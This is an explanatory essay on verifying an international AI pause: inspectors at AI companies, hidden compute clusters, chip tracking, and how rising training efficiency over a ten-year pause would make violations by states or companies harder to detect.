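AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, and see how the companies used their chips. This would probably let them check whether the companies were following detailed rules on post-training. But they would also see the companies' methods, and might pass them to a competitor at home.

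These measures work only at sites the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use the results in a larger training run elsewhere. Small clusters are easier to hide because they need less electricity, fewer people and fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a violator who needs fewer chips can also obtain them more easily outside an agreement, for example by diverting them during transport.

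New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, which are spread around the world. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that untracked chips would worsen the problems posed by more efficient algorithms and by distributed training, in which a developer splits one run between several sites.

### The dispute over the hardwired pause

Those who proposed the hardwired pause mostly accept these limits. They write in Mint that a small training run on one computer may be impossible to detect. Their claim covers runs well beyond today's frontier, which they say would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to convince the world that all those chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that companies leave records when they buy such expensive equipment and deduct the cost from their taxes.

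A training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the largest known one, would currently take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. But the proposed pause would last about ten years. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the same result would need only five H100s by the end. To keep the requirement above 10,000 H100s, efficiency would have to improve by less than about 1.4-fold a year.

Extrapolating gains in training efficiency for ten years is probably too pessimistic, since the plan would phase out the chips that efficiency research needs. The paper concedes that violations could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient. It also says that a pause might fail without a complete enough count of existing chips.

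Their critics doubt that governments could complete that count, or keep cooperating for so long. *We need a hardware moratorium now* considers data centres easy to hide, which contradicts the view that large sites are hard to hide. Amodei objects that a pause is infeasible, more because of rival states than because of technology.

*AI breakout time* raises a problem with starting a pause late. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, so the more capable those models are when a pause begins, the less time a violator would need to reach a dangerous level. The hardwired-pause paper argues that countries would keep to an agreement because cheating would cost them the agreement's future benefits. That loss would deter a country less if it thought it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.
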